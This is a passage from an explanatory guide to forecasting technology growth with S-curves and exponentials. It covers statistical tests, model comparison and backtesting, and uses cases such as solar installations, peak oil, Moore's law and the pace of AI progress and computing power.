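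Plotting growth rates against the readings they were calculated from can create a slope where none exists. If a reading is too low, the growth rate that follows it will be too high, so the point lands too far left and too far up, and enough such points create a downward slope. *Estimation of Density-Dependent Mortality of Juvenile Bivalves in the Wadden Sea* describes the same bias in regressions on shellfish counts. *Dynamics of a goshawk population across half a century* checked for a false slope by simulating exponential growth. The simulated populations had an average slope of −0.11, compared with −0.22 for the real one.

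A simple remedy for measurement error is to plot each growth rate against the geometric mean of the two readings used to calculate it, as in the fits above. Errors in the first and second readings then push the slope in opposite directions. Plotting against the first reading alone would have put the logistic ceiling at about 620.

Franses, in *The Gompertz Curve*, proposed a test for choosing between a Gompertz curve and a logistic curve. The logarithm of the growth rate falls in a straight line over time on a Gompertz curve, but bends downwards on a logistic curve. Franses regresses that logarithm on time and time squared, and tests whether the squared term is statistically significant. For tractors in Spain, the squared term's t ratio (the estimate divided by its standard error) was −3.7, which points to a logistic curve. For cars in the Netherlands it was 0.6, so he kept the Gompertz curve.

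The simulated series gives a t ratio of 0.2, so a forecaster using this test would wrongly choose Gompertz. The forecaster can't detect a bend that small from nine noisy growth rates.

The Dutch example also shows that a good fit is weak evidence about the ceiling. Using data for 1965 to 1989, Franses calculated a separate ceiling from each year's figure, and all 25 fell between 6.0 and 6.4 million cars. He took this as evidence that the ceiling was stable, but every calculation used the same fitted curve, so the narrow range shows only that the curve passed close to the data. His central forecast for 2010 was 6.1 million cars, but the Netherlands had about 7.6 million that year.

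### Step 3: Decide what kind of error the data contain

Ordinary least squares picks the curve that minimises the sum of squared errors. When applied to raw readings, it gives the largest readings most of the influence. In the example, a 10% error is 43 units in the last reading and less than 2 in the first. After squaring, the last error counts 600 times as much. Taking logarithms first makes a 10% error count about the same in any reading.

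An exponential fitted to the raw readings has a growth rate of 0.30 and starts at 31, although the first reading was 17.6. Fitted to the logarithms, it has a growth rate of 0.35 and starts at 21. The logistic curve has a ceiling of just over 1,000 when fitted to the raw readings and about 655 when fitted to the logarithms.

The raw fit comes closer to the true ceiling here only because it relies mostly on the last three readings, which happen to have errors below 5%. Fitting logarithms is the right choice because the simulated errors are proportional to the readings. If the errors had a constant absolute size, fitting logarithms would give too much weight to the small early readings, which would then be the least reliable in percentage terms.

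Plotting the fitted errors against the level usually helps to show whether the error is constant or changes with the level. For technologies that grow a hundredfold, assuming a constant absolute error is often absurd. Sharp and colleagues simulated early growth from a level of 0.72, using the noise they had estimated from a whole logistic curve (a standard deviation of 2.3), and some of the simulated populations were negative. As a compromise, Lee, Lu and Horng (1992), in *Technological forecasting with nonlinear models*, fit S-curves directly but include a power transformation and allow one year's error to be related to the next.

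### Step 4: Test whether the ceiling is infinite

*The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) writes exponential growth as logistic growth with an infinitely high ceiling. If L is the ceiling, exponential growth is the case where 1/L = 0, so we can test whether growth has slowed by testing whether 1/L is greater than zero.

The likelihood-ratio test compares how well the two models fit. For least squares with n readings, its statistic is

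n × ln(S₀/S₁)

where S₀ and S₁ are the sums of squared errors of the exponential and the logistic curve. On the logarithms of the ten readings these are 0.168 and 0.048, so the statistic is 12.5.

The textbook threshold for one extra parameter, at the 5% level, is 3.84. It applies when the parameter can lie on either side of the tested value, but 1/L cannot be negative if L is a ceiling. When growth is exponential, noise makes it look faster than exponential about half the time. The best allowed fit is then 1/L = 0, and the statistic is zero. The rest of the time, the statistic follows the usual chi-squared distribution. Brazzale and Mameli (2022), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, trace this half-and-half mixture to a 1954 result by Herman Chernoff.

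The correct 5% threshold is therefore 2.71, the value that the chi-squared distribution exceeds 10% of the time. A forecaster who uses 3.84 will raise a false alarm only 2.5% of the time, but will miss more real slowdowns. Brazzale and Mameli mention another solution, which is to enlarge the range of the parameter. Here that means allowing negative values of 1/L, which describe growth that speeds up. The usual threshold of 3.84 then applies.

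Both thresholds assume a large sample. With ten readings, an approximation based on the t-distribution raises the 2.71 threshold to about 4.1. A safer method is to simulate a thousand exponential series with the fitted growth rate and noise, fit both curves to each, and count how often the statistic exceeds 12.5. Under the t-distribution approximation, the statistic would exceed 12.5 in about one series in 500, so the evidence of slowing is strong.

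The slope in step 2 was much less convincing because the growth rates in the simulated series contain less information than the logarithms of the levels. This is because each error affects only one reading. If a good year also raised every later level, the growth rates would be the right data to test, and the evidence would be weak.

Real technologies have both kinds of error. Dennis and Taper (1994), in *Density Dependence in Time Series Observations of Natural Populations*, built a likelihood-ratio test that compares slowing growth with random exponential growth. Fox and Risdell Smith were not convinced that it improved on an older test by the statistician Michael Bulmer. But they warned that Bulmer's test cannot distinguish errors that persist from one period to the next from a real slowdown, and suspected that other tests have similar trouble. A run of fitted errors with the same sign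 is therefore a reason to distrust a significant result.

If the test finds no slowing, the next step is to check the confidence interval. Colorado State University's *Lecture 6 Evidence for density dependence* (2017) explains that a narrow interval around "no slowing" supports that conclusion, while a wide one means the data contain little information. In the example, the 95% interval for a logistic ceiling runs from about 450 to 1,350. It contains the true value only because the forecaster happened to assume the right curve.

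### How much slowing the test can detect

A forecaster can estimate in advance whether the test has a reasonable chance of detecting slowing growth by comparing the noise in the data, say 20%, with the gap between a logistic curve and the matching exponential above it. On a logarithmic scale, this gap is −ln(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the ceiling reached (see the first section).

| Share of ceiling reached | Gap | Gap divided by noise |
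|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.5 |
| 33% | 0.405 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 3.5 |

If the early growth rate is already known, the gap between the S-curve and the exponential looks large enough to see at a third of the ceiling. It is harder to see when the exponential is fitted to the same data, because the fitted curve can follow most of the bend.

In year 8 of the example, at 34% of the ceiling, the true curve is 0.41 below its matching exponential. But an exponential fitted to the true levels for years 0 to 8 misses the year-8 level by only 0.08, less than half the noise. With 20% noise and a 5% false-alarm rate, the likelihood-ratio test on nine such readings would detect the slowing only about 15% of the time.

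With 10% noise and the tenth reading, the chance rises to about 60%. The strong result in step 4 was therefore partly luck. The first two readings were too low and several middle ones too high, which exaggerated the bend and made the fitted ceiling 655 instead of 1,000.

### Step 5: Compare the models that remain

A curve with more parameters can always fit past data at least as well as a simpler version of the same curve. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) therefore adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, and a corrected version, AICc, raises the penalty for small samples. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses the logarithm of the number of readings as the penalty for each parameter. Lower scores are better on all three.

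| Model | Sum of squared errors | AICc above the lowest | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.168 | 8.3 | none |
| Logistic | 0.048 | 1.8 | 655 |
| Gompertz | 0.040 | 0 | about 6,000 |

AICc gives little support to the exponential, but it ranks the wrong S-curve, Gompertz, first by 1.8 points. The gap is the same under BIC because the two S-curves have the same number of parameters. A difference that small is weak evidence, and a forecaster who used only the top-ranked curve would report a ceiling six times too high.

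Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, sorted 29 models that researchers had proposed for technological forecasting into three classes by the timing of the inflection point. They tried to choose among the models using measures of fit and stability. On simulated data, where the right answer is known, they found it easier to identify a class of suitable models than the single best one.

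In *Technological Growth-Curves*, Young (1993) collected many growth series, sorted them by their characteristics, and fitted nine curves to each to see which curve forecast each kind of data best. He then proposed using the characteristics of the data to choose a curve before fitting any.

Two models can also differ widely in AICc and still make similar predictions. In an example from the American Fisheries Society's *Individual Growth*, which relates the length of fish to their age, a Richards curve beats a logistic one by 10.7 points, yet the two curves predict almost the same lengths within the range of the data. For a technology at an early stage, though, nearly everything the forecaster wants to know lies outside the range of the data.

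Cross-validation is a more direct check. The forecaster hides some readings, fits the model to the rest and scores its predictions of the hidden ones. The hidden readings are usually chosen at random, so the model may predict year 4 using years 3 and 5. That tests how well the curve fills a gap, which is much easier than forecasting.

### Step 6: Make the forecasts that would have been possible earlier

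In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster fits each model to all the data up to a past date, forecasts the later readings, then moves the date forward and repeats. The next table shows this test for year 9, when the reading was 431.

| Data used | Exponential | Logistic | Gompertz | Logistic ceiling | Gompertz ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0–6 | 722 | 404 | 502 | 610 | 42,000 |
| Years 0–7 | 614 | 348 | 420 | 460 | 5,100 |
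| Years 0–8 | 552 | 377 | 418 | 540 | 5,000 |

All three exponential forecasts are too high, by 28% to 68%. Repeated errors in one direction are a stronger warning than a single bad forecast, though these three are not independent because they overlap. The logistic forecasts are 6% to 19% too low, and the Gompertz forecasts have the smallest errors on average.

The forecasts for year 9 are much less informative about the ceilings. The Gompertz forecasts made in years 7 and 8 were both within 3% of the actual year 9 level, with a ceiling about five times too high. The logistic ceiling estimated in year 7 was 460, which the true level passes in year 10. *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (Meade and Islam, 2001) concludes that short-term forecasts are good indicators of whether a diffusion model is appropriate. They are useful for rejecting models, but in this example they cannot distinguish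 between two S-curves that agree for the next few years.

Meade and Islam (1995), in *Forecasting with growth curves*, ran a large test of this kind on real data, with a single starting date for each series. They fitted 17 models to 20 years of telephone adoption in 15 countries and compared the forecasts with the next 10 or 11 years of data. The simple logistic, the Gompertz and a "local" logistic curve significantly outperformed more complicated models such as the extended logistic.

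Any test should also include a simple forecast for comparison. *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018) studied 25 technologies that were losing ground to newer ones. Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three points consistently did at least as well as the S-curve models. In the simulated series, a line through the readings for years 6 to 8 gives 385 for year 9, slightly closer to the actual value than the logistic curve's 377.

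The forecaster must also avoid using information that arrived after the forecast date. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, point out that statistical agencies often revise their figures, so testing a model on today's version of old data can make it look better than it would have been at the time. Choosing a model after seeing the whole series and then testing it on the earlier part can have the same effect.

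### Step 7: Look for a sudden break

Growth in US electricity sales and processor clock speeds slowed abruptly. A model of such a break uses one exponential up to the break date and a slower-growing one afterwards. The forecaster tries each possible break date and keeps the one that fits the data best.

For the simulated series, the best break date is year 5, with a growth rate of 0.42 before it and 0.26 after it. The sum of squared errors is 0.044, between those of the logistic and Gompertz curves. The data come from a smooth curve with no real break in year 5, but a sudden change in the growth rate fits them as well as a gradual one.

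Testing for a break needs its own threshold. Searching over many dates makes it more likely that noise will look like a break, and the break date has no meaning if growth never changed. Brazzale and Mameli list change-points among the cases in which the standard theory fails. The forecaster can also use simulation here, by generating exponential series without a break, searching each for its best break date, and measuring how much the fit improves by chance.

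A break and a smooth bend lead to different forecasts. After the break in the example, growth stays at 0.26 a year, while on the fitted logistic curve it drops to 0.15 in the following year. This difference is smaller than the error in a single growth rate, so one more reading would not show which forecast is right. By year 11 the break forecast is 730 and the logistic forecast is 530, a gap about three times the noise, and the new readings would probably fit one better than the other.

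Outside evidence can settle sooner whether a break in the growth trend is real. A break that coincides with a known event, such as the 1973 oil embargo or a change in the law, is more believable than one found only by searching the data.

None of these steps protects against a break that has yet to happen. In the simulations in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, when a break came after the end of the data, it dominated the forecast errors, and the method of choosing a model hardly mattered. The range across fitted models will therefore usually be too narrow, and forecasts should allow for events that the past data do not contain.

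### Step 8: Report the range

Three models remain after the tests, and they fit the ten readings about equally well. The table shows their forecasts alongside those of the rejected exponential.

| Model | Year 11 | Year 14 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 530 | 620 | 650 |
| Gompertz | 650 | 1,090 | 2,200 |
| Exponential with a break in year 5 | 730 | 1,600 | 7,800 |
| Exponential without a break | 1,030 | 2,960 | 24,700 |
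| True level | 630 | 850 | 990 |

The surviving models' forecasts differ by a factor of 1.4 for year 11 and by a factor of 12 for year 20, and the forecaster has no statistical reason to prefer any of them. She can forecast two years ahead with fair confidence, but for year 20 she should give the whole range or say that the answer depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve. In *The use of growth curves in forecasting market development*, Meade (1984) doubted the value of long-term forecasts from growth curves.

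Each model also has its own uncertainty, which the table leaves out. Meade and Islam's *Prediction intervals for growth curve forecasts* examines three ways to calculate it. The easiest is bootstrapping, in which the forecaster refits the curve to many simulated or resampled versions of the data and records how much the forecasts vary.

If a decision requires a single number, averaging the forecasts of several models is usually safer than using the best-fitting one. In the 1998 study, Meade and Islam found that combined forecasts tended to beat the individual models. Petropoulos and colleagues describe about fifty years of evidence for combining as nearly unanimous. In *Pooling of Forecasts*, Hendry and Clements (2002) explain why combining works when each model is wrong in a different way, especially if the process being forecast can shift suddenly. They add that a plain average may do better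 than weights estimated from the data.

In the example, the average of the logistic and Gompertz forecasts for year 14 is about 850, the true level. That is a coincidence, since the same average is more than 40% too high for year 20. Averaging helps most when the models' errors fall on opposite sides of the truth, as these two did. Adding a third S-curve that slows as early as the logistic would mostly count the same guess twice. The exponential with a break is a more useful addition if the forecaster thinks a sudden change is plausible. It raises the average for year 14 to 1,100, which is less accurate, but she couldn't have known that in year 9.

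## How long trends last, and plateaus announced too early

Three models passed the tests on the simulated series, and their forecasts for year 20 differed by a factor of 12. When the data are consistent with such different forecasts and nobody understands what drives the trend, a forecaster can still check how similar forecasts have turned out.

Clock speeds, airliners and electricity demand are a poor guide to how often and how badly extrapolation fails, since people who write about forecasting choose such cases because the trend bent. Few people remember a forecast of steady growth that came true. To measure the failures fairly, a researcher has to choose trends without looking at how they ended.

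### Samples chosen in advance

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues gathered every series they could find that gave a product's inflation-adjusted unit cost and production for at least ten years without a gap. The 62 series covered products from transistors to beer and were 10 to 39 years long. The researchers ran a rolling-origin test on each series.

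The researchers tested six formulas for forecasting costs. Under a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, it falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. The choice of product affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of formula.

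The errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of five or more.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow this way. In their model, the logarithm of a product's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks do not wear off. A forecast τ years ahead goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which adds τ to the expected squared error. The forecaster also has to estimate the yearly change from m past changes, and any mistake in it repeats every year, which adds τ²/m. Measured in units of the variance of one year's shock, the expected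 squared error is

τ + τ²/m

The table applies this to a product whose yearly cost changes scatter by about 10% around the trend. It shows the factor by which a typical forecast is wrong.

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. That raises the typical error at 20 years from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of about 4. Longer histories gave better forecasts, as the formula implies.

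Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. If trends usually flattened soon after someone extrapolated them, most of those forecasts would have been too optimistic. Beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though fewer series were long enough to test.

Their sample probably makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, that had not improved significantly over the whole period. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known to leave those out. About three quarters of the remaining technologies are chemicals and metals, and the chemical data come from a book published in 1972, so they stop just before the oil embargo raised the cost of many of the raw materials. Neither study tried an S-curve, so the results show how large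 the errors from steady extrapolation are, but not whether a curve with a ceiling would have done better.

A newer test found errors in the opposite direction. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies, made from various past years, with actual costs in 2019. Forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws were more accurate than the experts' forecasts, which generally had narrower ranges that contained the outcome less often. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. One of the researchers warned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covers a single period and that the six technologies are related.

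Wright's law gives forecasters one reason to expect a slowdown. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used data on 51 products to explain why Wright's law usually performs about as well as Moore's law. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate, both laws give the same steady fall in cost. Their forecasts differ only when production growth changes, and solar power may now be reaching that point.

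### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The 2010 edition's scenario projected that the world would add less than 10 gigawatts of solar capacity a year and reach about 85 gigawatts by 2017. DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018) reported that the actual total was 402 gigawatts. The same outlook projected 470 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2017, but the actual figure was 353.

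The IEA repeatedly made the mistake of projecting that solar installations would stay at about their current level. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* includes a chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares successive IEA outlooks with the record. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then again projected little change.

An IEA spokesman told DW that critics misunderstood the outlook, which contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on government policies. The distinction is fair, because a scenario describes what would happen under stated conditions. But it doesn't excuse the IEA's record, because the agency's medium-term reports of 2013 to 2016 did contain forecasts. Carbon Brief compared those reports with the growth of all renewables and found that the IEA had forecast flat growth there too.

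Koomey also found the scenario internally inconsistent. It assumed that governments would renew their policies as they expired, but if those policies had produced rapid growth for a decade, there was no obvious reason they would suddenly produce none. Costs were a further problem. Even with yearly sales flat at 100 gigawatts, twenty years of additions would have multiplied the 2017 total by six. Solar panels had become 20% to 25% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, so their cost would have fallen by about half.

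Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who favour a fully renewable energy supply, wrote in pv magazine that their study of the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate but the solar projections far too low. Even in the most ambitious scenario of 2022, yearly solar additions peaked at 657 gigawatts, in 2040. The world added 664 gigawatts in 2025 according to Casey (2026), *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025*, or 634 gigawatts according to the IEA.

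Then installations fell. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the IEA expected 547 gigawatts for the year, a drop of 14%. The research firm BloombergNEF expected 556, down from the 649 it had forecast in August. The main cause was a 2025 rule change in China that made solar producers sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices. Another firm, GlobalData, also blames policy in the United States and Pakistan, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026).

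One fall in solar additions after a change in the law is weak evidence of a ceiling. The world had just over 3,000 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025. If additions peaked that year, marking the inflection point of a logistic curve, the ceiling would be around 6,000. But the IEA expects another 3,600 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), which would take the total past 6,000 with no sign of levelling off. BloombergNEF does see several large markets becoming saturated, with more hours in which solar plants have to switch off.

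The IEA's new forecast is once again close to flat, averaging 600 gigawatts of additions a year. If it is right this time, Wright's law implies that costs will fall more slowly. Adding 600 gigawatts would raise the cumulative total by 20% in 2026 but only 10% in 2031, so the yearly fall in cost would shrink from about 6–7% to 3–4%. A forecaster using Moore's law would expect costs to keep falling at the same rate.

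### Peak oil and the end of Moore's law

In 1956 the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert fitted bell-shaped curves to annual oil production. Cumulative production then follows an S-curve whose ceiling is the total amount of recoverable oil. He forecast that US production would peak between 1965 and 1970, and the method gained its reputation when production peaked in 1970.

Hubbert's forecasts for world oil production were much less accurate. In 1956 he expected a peak in about 2000, at 12.5 billion barrels a year, a level the world passed in the 1960s. In 1974 he moved the date to 1995. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère wrote in 1998 that conventional oil would probably peak within ten years, and Kenneth Deffeyes, who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, predicted a peak on Thanksgiving Day 2005. World output rose from about 82 million barrels a day in 2005 to about 97 million in 2024.

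These forecasters had treated recoverable oil as a fixed quantity, but it grows when prices rise or engineers learn to extract more. US production fell by almost half after 1970, then recovered as companies began fracturing shale, and passed its old peak in 2018. Campbell and Laherrère's forecast is partly defensible because it was about conventional oil, and the IEA said in 2010 that conventional crude production had probably peaked in 2006. Most of the growth in oil production since then has come from other sources.

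In 1965 Gordon Moore expected the exponential growth now called Moore's law to last a decade or longer, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). Others have announced its end many times since, yet the number of transistors in the largest processors kept growing at about its old pace. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in the journal *Science* that the industry had no known solutions to several problems it would soon meet. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, declared the law dead in 2010. Robert Colwell, who had led the design of several Intel processors, said in 2013 that it would end in about 2020 or 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared it dead again in 2022.

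Some of these people were right, but about a quantity other than the transistor count. Dally complained that shrinking transistors no longer saved as much power as before, which is the same problem that stopped clock speeds from rising. Huang was talking about cost, and the price of a transistor no longer falls as fast as it did. The count has kept rising partly because manufacturers join several pieces of silicon in one package and charge more for it. Anyone who announces the end of a trend should say which quantity will stop growing.

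A company can also mistake its own plateau for its industry's. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites Clayton Christensen's 1992 work on disk drives, in which individual components seemed to follow S-curves. Christensen pointed out that the flattening occurred only at particular firms.

These premature announcements of plateaus are also a selected sample. The people who made them are famous for having been wrong, like those who forecast 10 GHz processors. The examples prove that the error is common enough to worry about, but they don't show whether it is more common than the opposite error.

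### Expecting a trend to last as long as it has lasted

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed that a trend nobody understands should by default be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted, a rule he calls Lindy's law. He had collected examples of plateaus forecast too early, including the solar outlooks, UN projections that falling birth rates would soon level off, and a Wharton analysis of AI time horizons. He illustrates the rule with geysers. Someone who knows only that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago should expect the next eruption within minutes or hours, while a geyser that has been quiet for 100,000 years is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour.

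Alexander dated the current AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old, and put the chance that it would end within two years at 22%. The figure comes from a short calculation:

1. Assume that the present is a random moment in the trend's life, so that the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
2. If the trend ends within two years, its whole life is less than nine years, so more than 7/9 of it is already over.
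3. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

If a trend has lasted *a* years, the chance that it ends within the next *y* years is *y*/(*a* + *y*), so it has a 50% chance of ending within the next *a* years.

Alexander says that the trend should last as long again "on average", but this is true only of the median. The mean under this formula is infinite, because very long-lived trends are just common enough to raise it without limit. A related distribution, in which the mean remaining life equals the trend's age, gives a 40% chance that the trend will end within two years (1 − (7/9)²). Alexander admits that he doesn't know what his choice of distribution would mean for AI.

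The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the original argument in Nature in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Since nothing made the moment of his visit special, he gave himself a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's life, in which case it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. At 95% confidence, Gott's interval for the remaining life runs from 1/39 of the current age to 39 times it. A seven-year-old trend would therefore last another nine weeks to 273 years.

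The physicist Carlton Caves objected in 2000 that Gott's rule works only for someone who has no idea how long such things usually last. He listed 24 dogs and offered to bet Gott that each of the six oldest, all over ten, would die before doubling its age. Gott declined, though his rule gave each dog an even chance of surviving that long.

Stated exactly, Caves's point is that the rule is right at every age only if half of the trends that reach any given age go on to double it. If trends of some kind end at a steady rate of 5% a year, a trend of any age has about a 10% chance of ending within two years. If growth uses up something finite, such as buyers or investors' money, a trend's old age is a reason to expect it to end sooner. By the beginning of 2002, clock speeds had been rising for about 30 years, so the rule would have given a 9% chance of the rise ending within three years. An engineer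 who knew about leakage and supply voltages had good reason to put the chance much higher.

So the rule is for people without that knowledge, as Alexander says. He recommends modelling the process first, and uses Lindy's law to answer people who dismiss the models but still expect AI progress to stop.

Even then, someone has to say when the trend began.

| Start of the AI trend | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
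|---|---|---|
| 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, his usual start of the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when progress on many AI tests sped up | 2 years | 50% |

OpenAI released the first GPT model in 2018, and starting from that year would give 20%. Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. The figures range from 12.5% to 50% because a trend that bends upwards in 2024 can be counted as either ending or continuing. A 2024 start is better for forecasting whether the present pace will last, while one of the earlier dates is better for forecasting whether progress will stop.

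### Recent forecasts of AI

Since 2025, most AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In October 2026, Todd scored his own forecasts and those of several groups, and some of his comparisons are below. FrontierMath is a test of very hard mathematics, LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test, and superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

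| Forecast | By whom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
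| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

He gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. The faster trend continued. He had also thought of test scores in absolute points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%.

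Todd doesn't discuss a bias in his sample. In October 2026, people could show that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too slow if AI had already passed it, but they couldn't yet show that it was too fast. Similarly, the researchers' forecast of 2054 could only be proved too slow this early. This bias doesn't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it makes the overall tally look more lopsided than the final one will be.

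Forecasts with a fixed end date have had more mixed results. Epoch AI, a research group, checked a survey that forecast AI test scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right, and most of the others were fairly close. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, predicting 88% when the actual score was 81%.

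Some people did overestimate the overall pace of AI progress. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's authors (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. AI companies' revenue, though, grew faster than in the scenario.

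The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* uses a sample that was fixed well in advance. In 2022 the institute asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and by mid-2025 it could score 38 questions. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across those 38, so the superforecasters' poor showing in Todd's comparison may be specific to AI.

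### When one error costs more than the other

Even when a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, the best decision may be to plan for more or less than it predicts. Suppose a firm facing the simulated series must now build enough capacity for year 14. The three remaining models forecast 620, 1,090 and 1,600 for that year, and the firm considers them equally likely.

Let u be the cost of each unit of capacity that it turns out to lack, and o the cost of each unit that stands idle. One more unit is worth building as long as the chance of needing it, times u, exceeds the chance of not needing it, times o. The firm should therefore build until the probability of having enough reaches

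u / (u + o)

| Cost of a missing unit compared with an idle one | Probability of having enough | Capacity to build |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 25% | 620 |
| Equal | 50% | 1,090 |
| Three times | 75% | 1,600 |

The forecast is the same in every row, but the right capacity varies by a factor of 2.6.

Suppose that preparing costs C and prevents a loss of D if the trend continues. For a yes-or-no decision, preparing is worthwhile if the probability of continuation is greater than C/D. The probability that the AI trend would last at least two more years was between 50% and 87.5%, depending on which of the possible start dates was used. If the loss prevented would be ten times the cost of preparing, the threshold is 10%, so a government should prepare whichever start date is correct. If preparing cost 70% of the loss, the decision would depend on the start date.

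A buyer who can order in small steps and cancel cheaply can reasonably follow the trend and stop when growth slows. But if preparation takes longer than the warning of a slowdown is likely to last, as it did for the utilities that ordered reactors, the buyer has to decide while the curve still looks exponential.

Forecasts that are too high often harm different people than forecasts that are too low. A manufacturer that had built enough solar factories to meet BloombergNEF's August forecast would have had 17% too much capacity by November. A grid operator that planned for 85 gigawatts of solar worldwide, when the figure turned out to be 402, would have been short of connections. Hans-Josef Fell, president of the pro-renewables Energy Watch Group, told DW that the IEA's low scenarios had probably done much to keep governments from taking renewables seriously for a decade or two, though he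 offered no measurement of that effect. A forecaster who serves both manufacturers and grid operators should publish the whole range of outcomes and let each decide which error would harm it more.

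## Reading the growth of AI computing power

A grid operator planning for AI data centres needs a forecast of electrical power, while a chip maker needs a forecast of sales. People often call both of these, and several other quantities, "AI compute". All are growing quickly but at very different rates, so a forecaster has to choose among them as carefully as among the four measures of a processor.

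### What is growing, and how fast

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Installed compute is the combined speed of all the AI chips in data centres. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The other quantities are spending, electrical power use and computation per dollar.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, covers the largest training runs. Juniewicz and You (2026) measured chip sales in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The electrical power figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the capital spending figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates installed compute and calculates computation per dollar from chip prices and sales.

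| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |
| Cost of the largest runs | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Installed compute worldwide, since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
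| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Computation per dollar spent on AI chips, since 2023 | 1.5× | 20 months |

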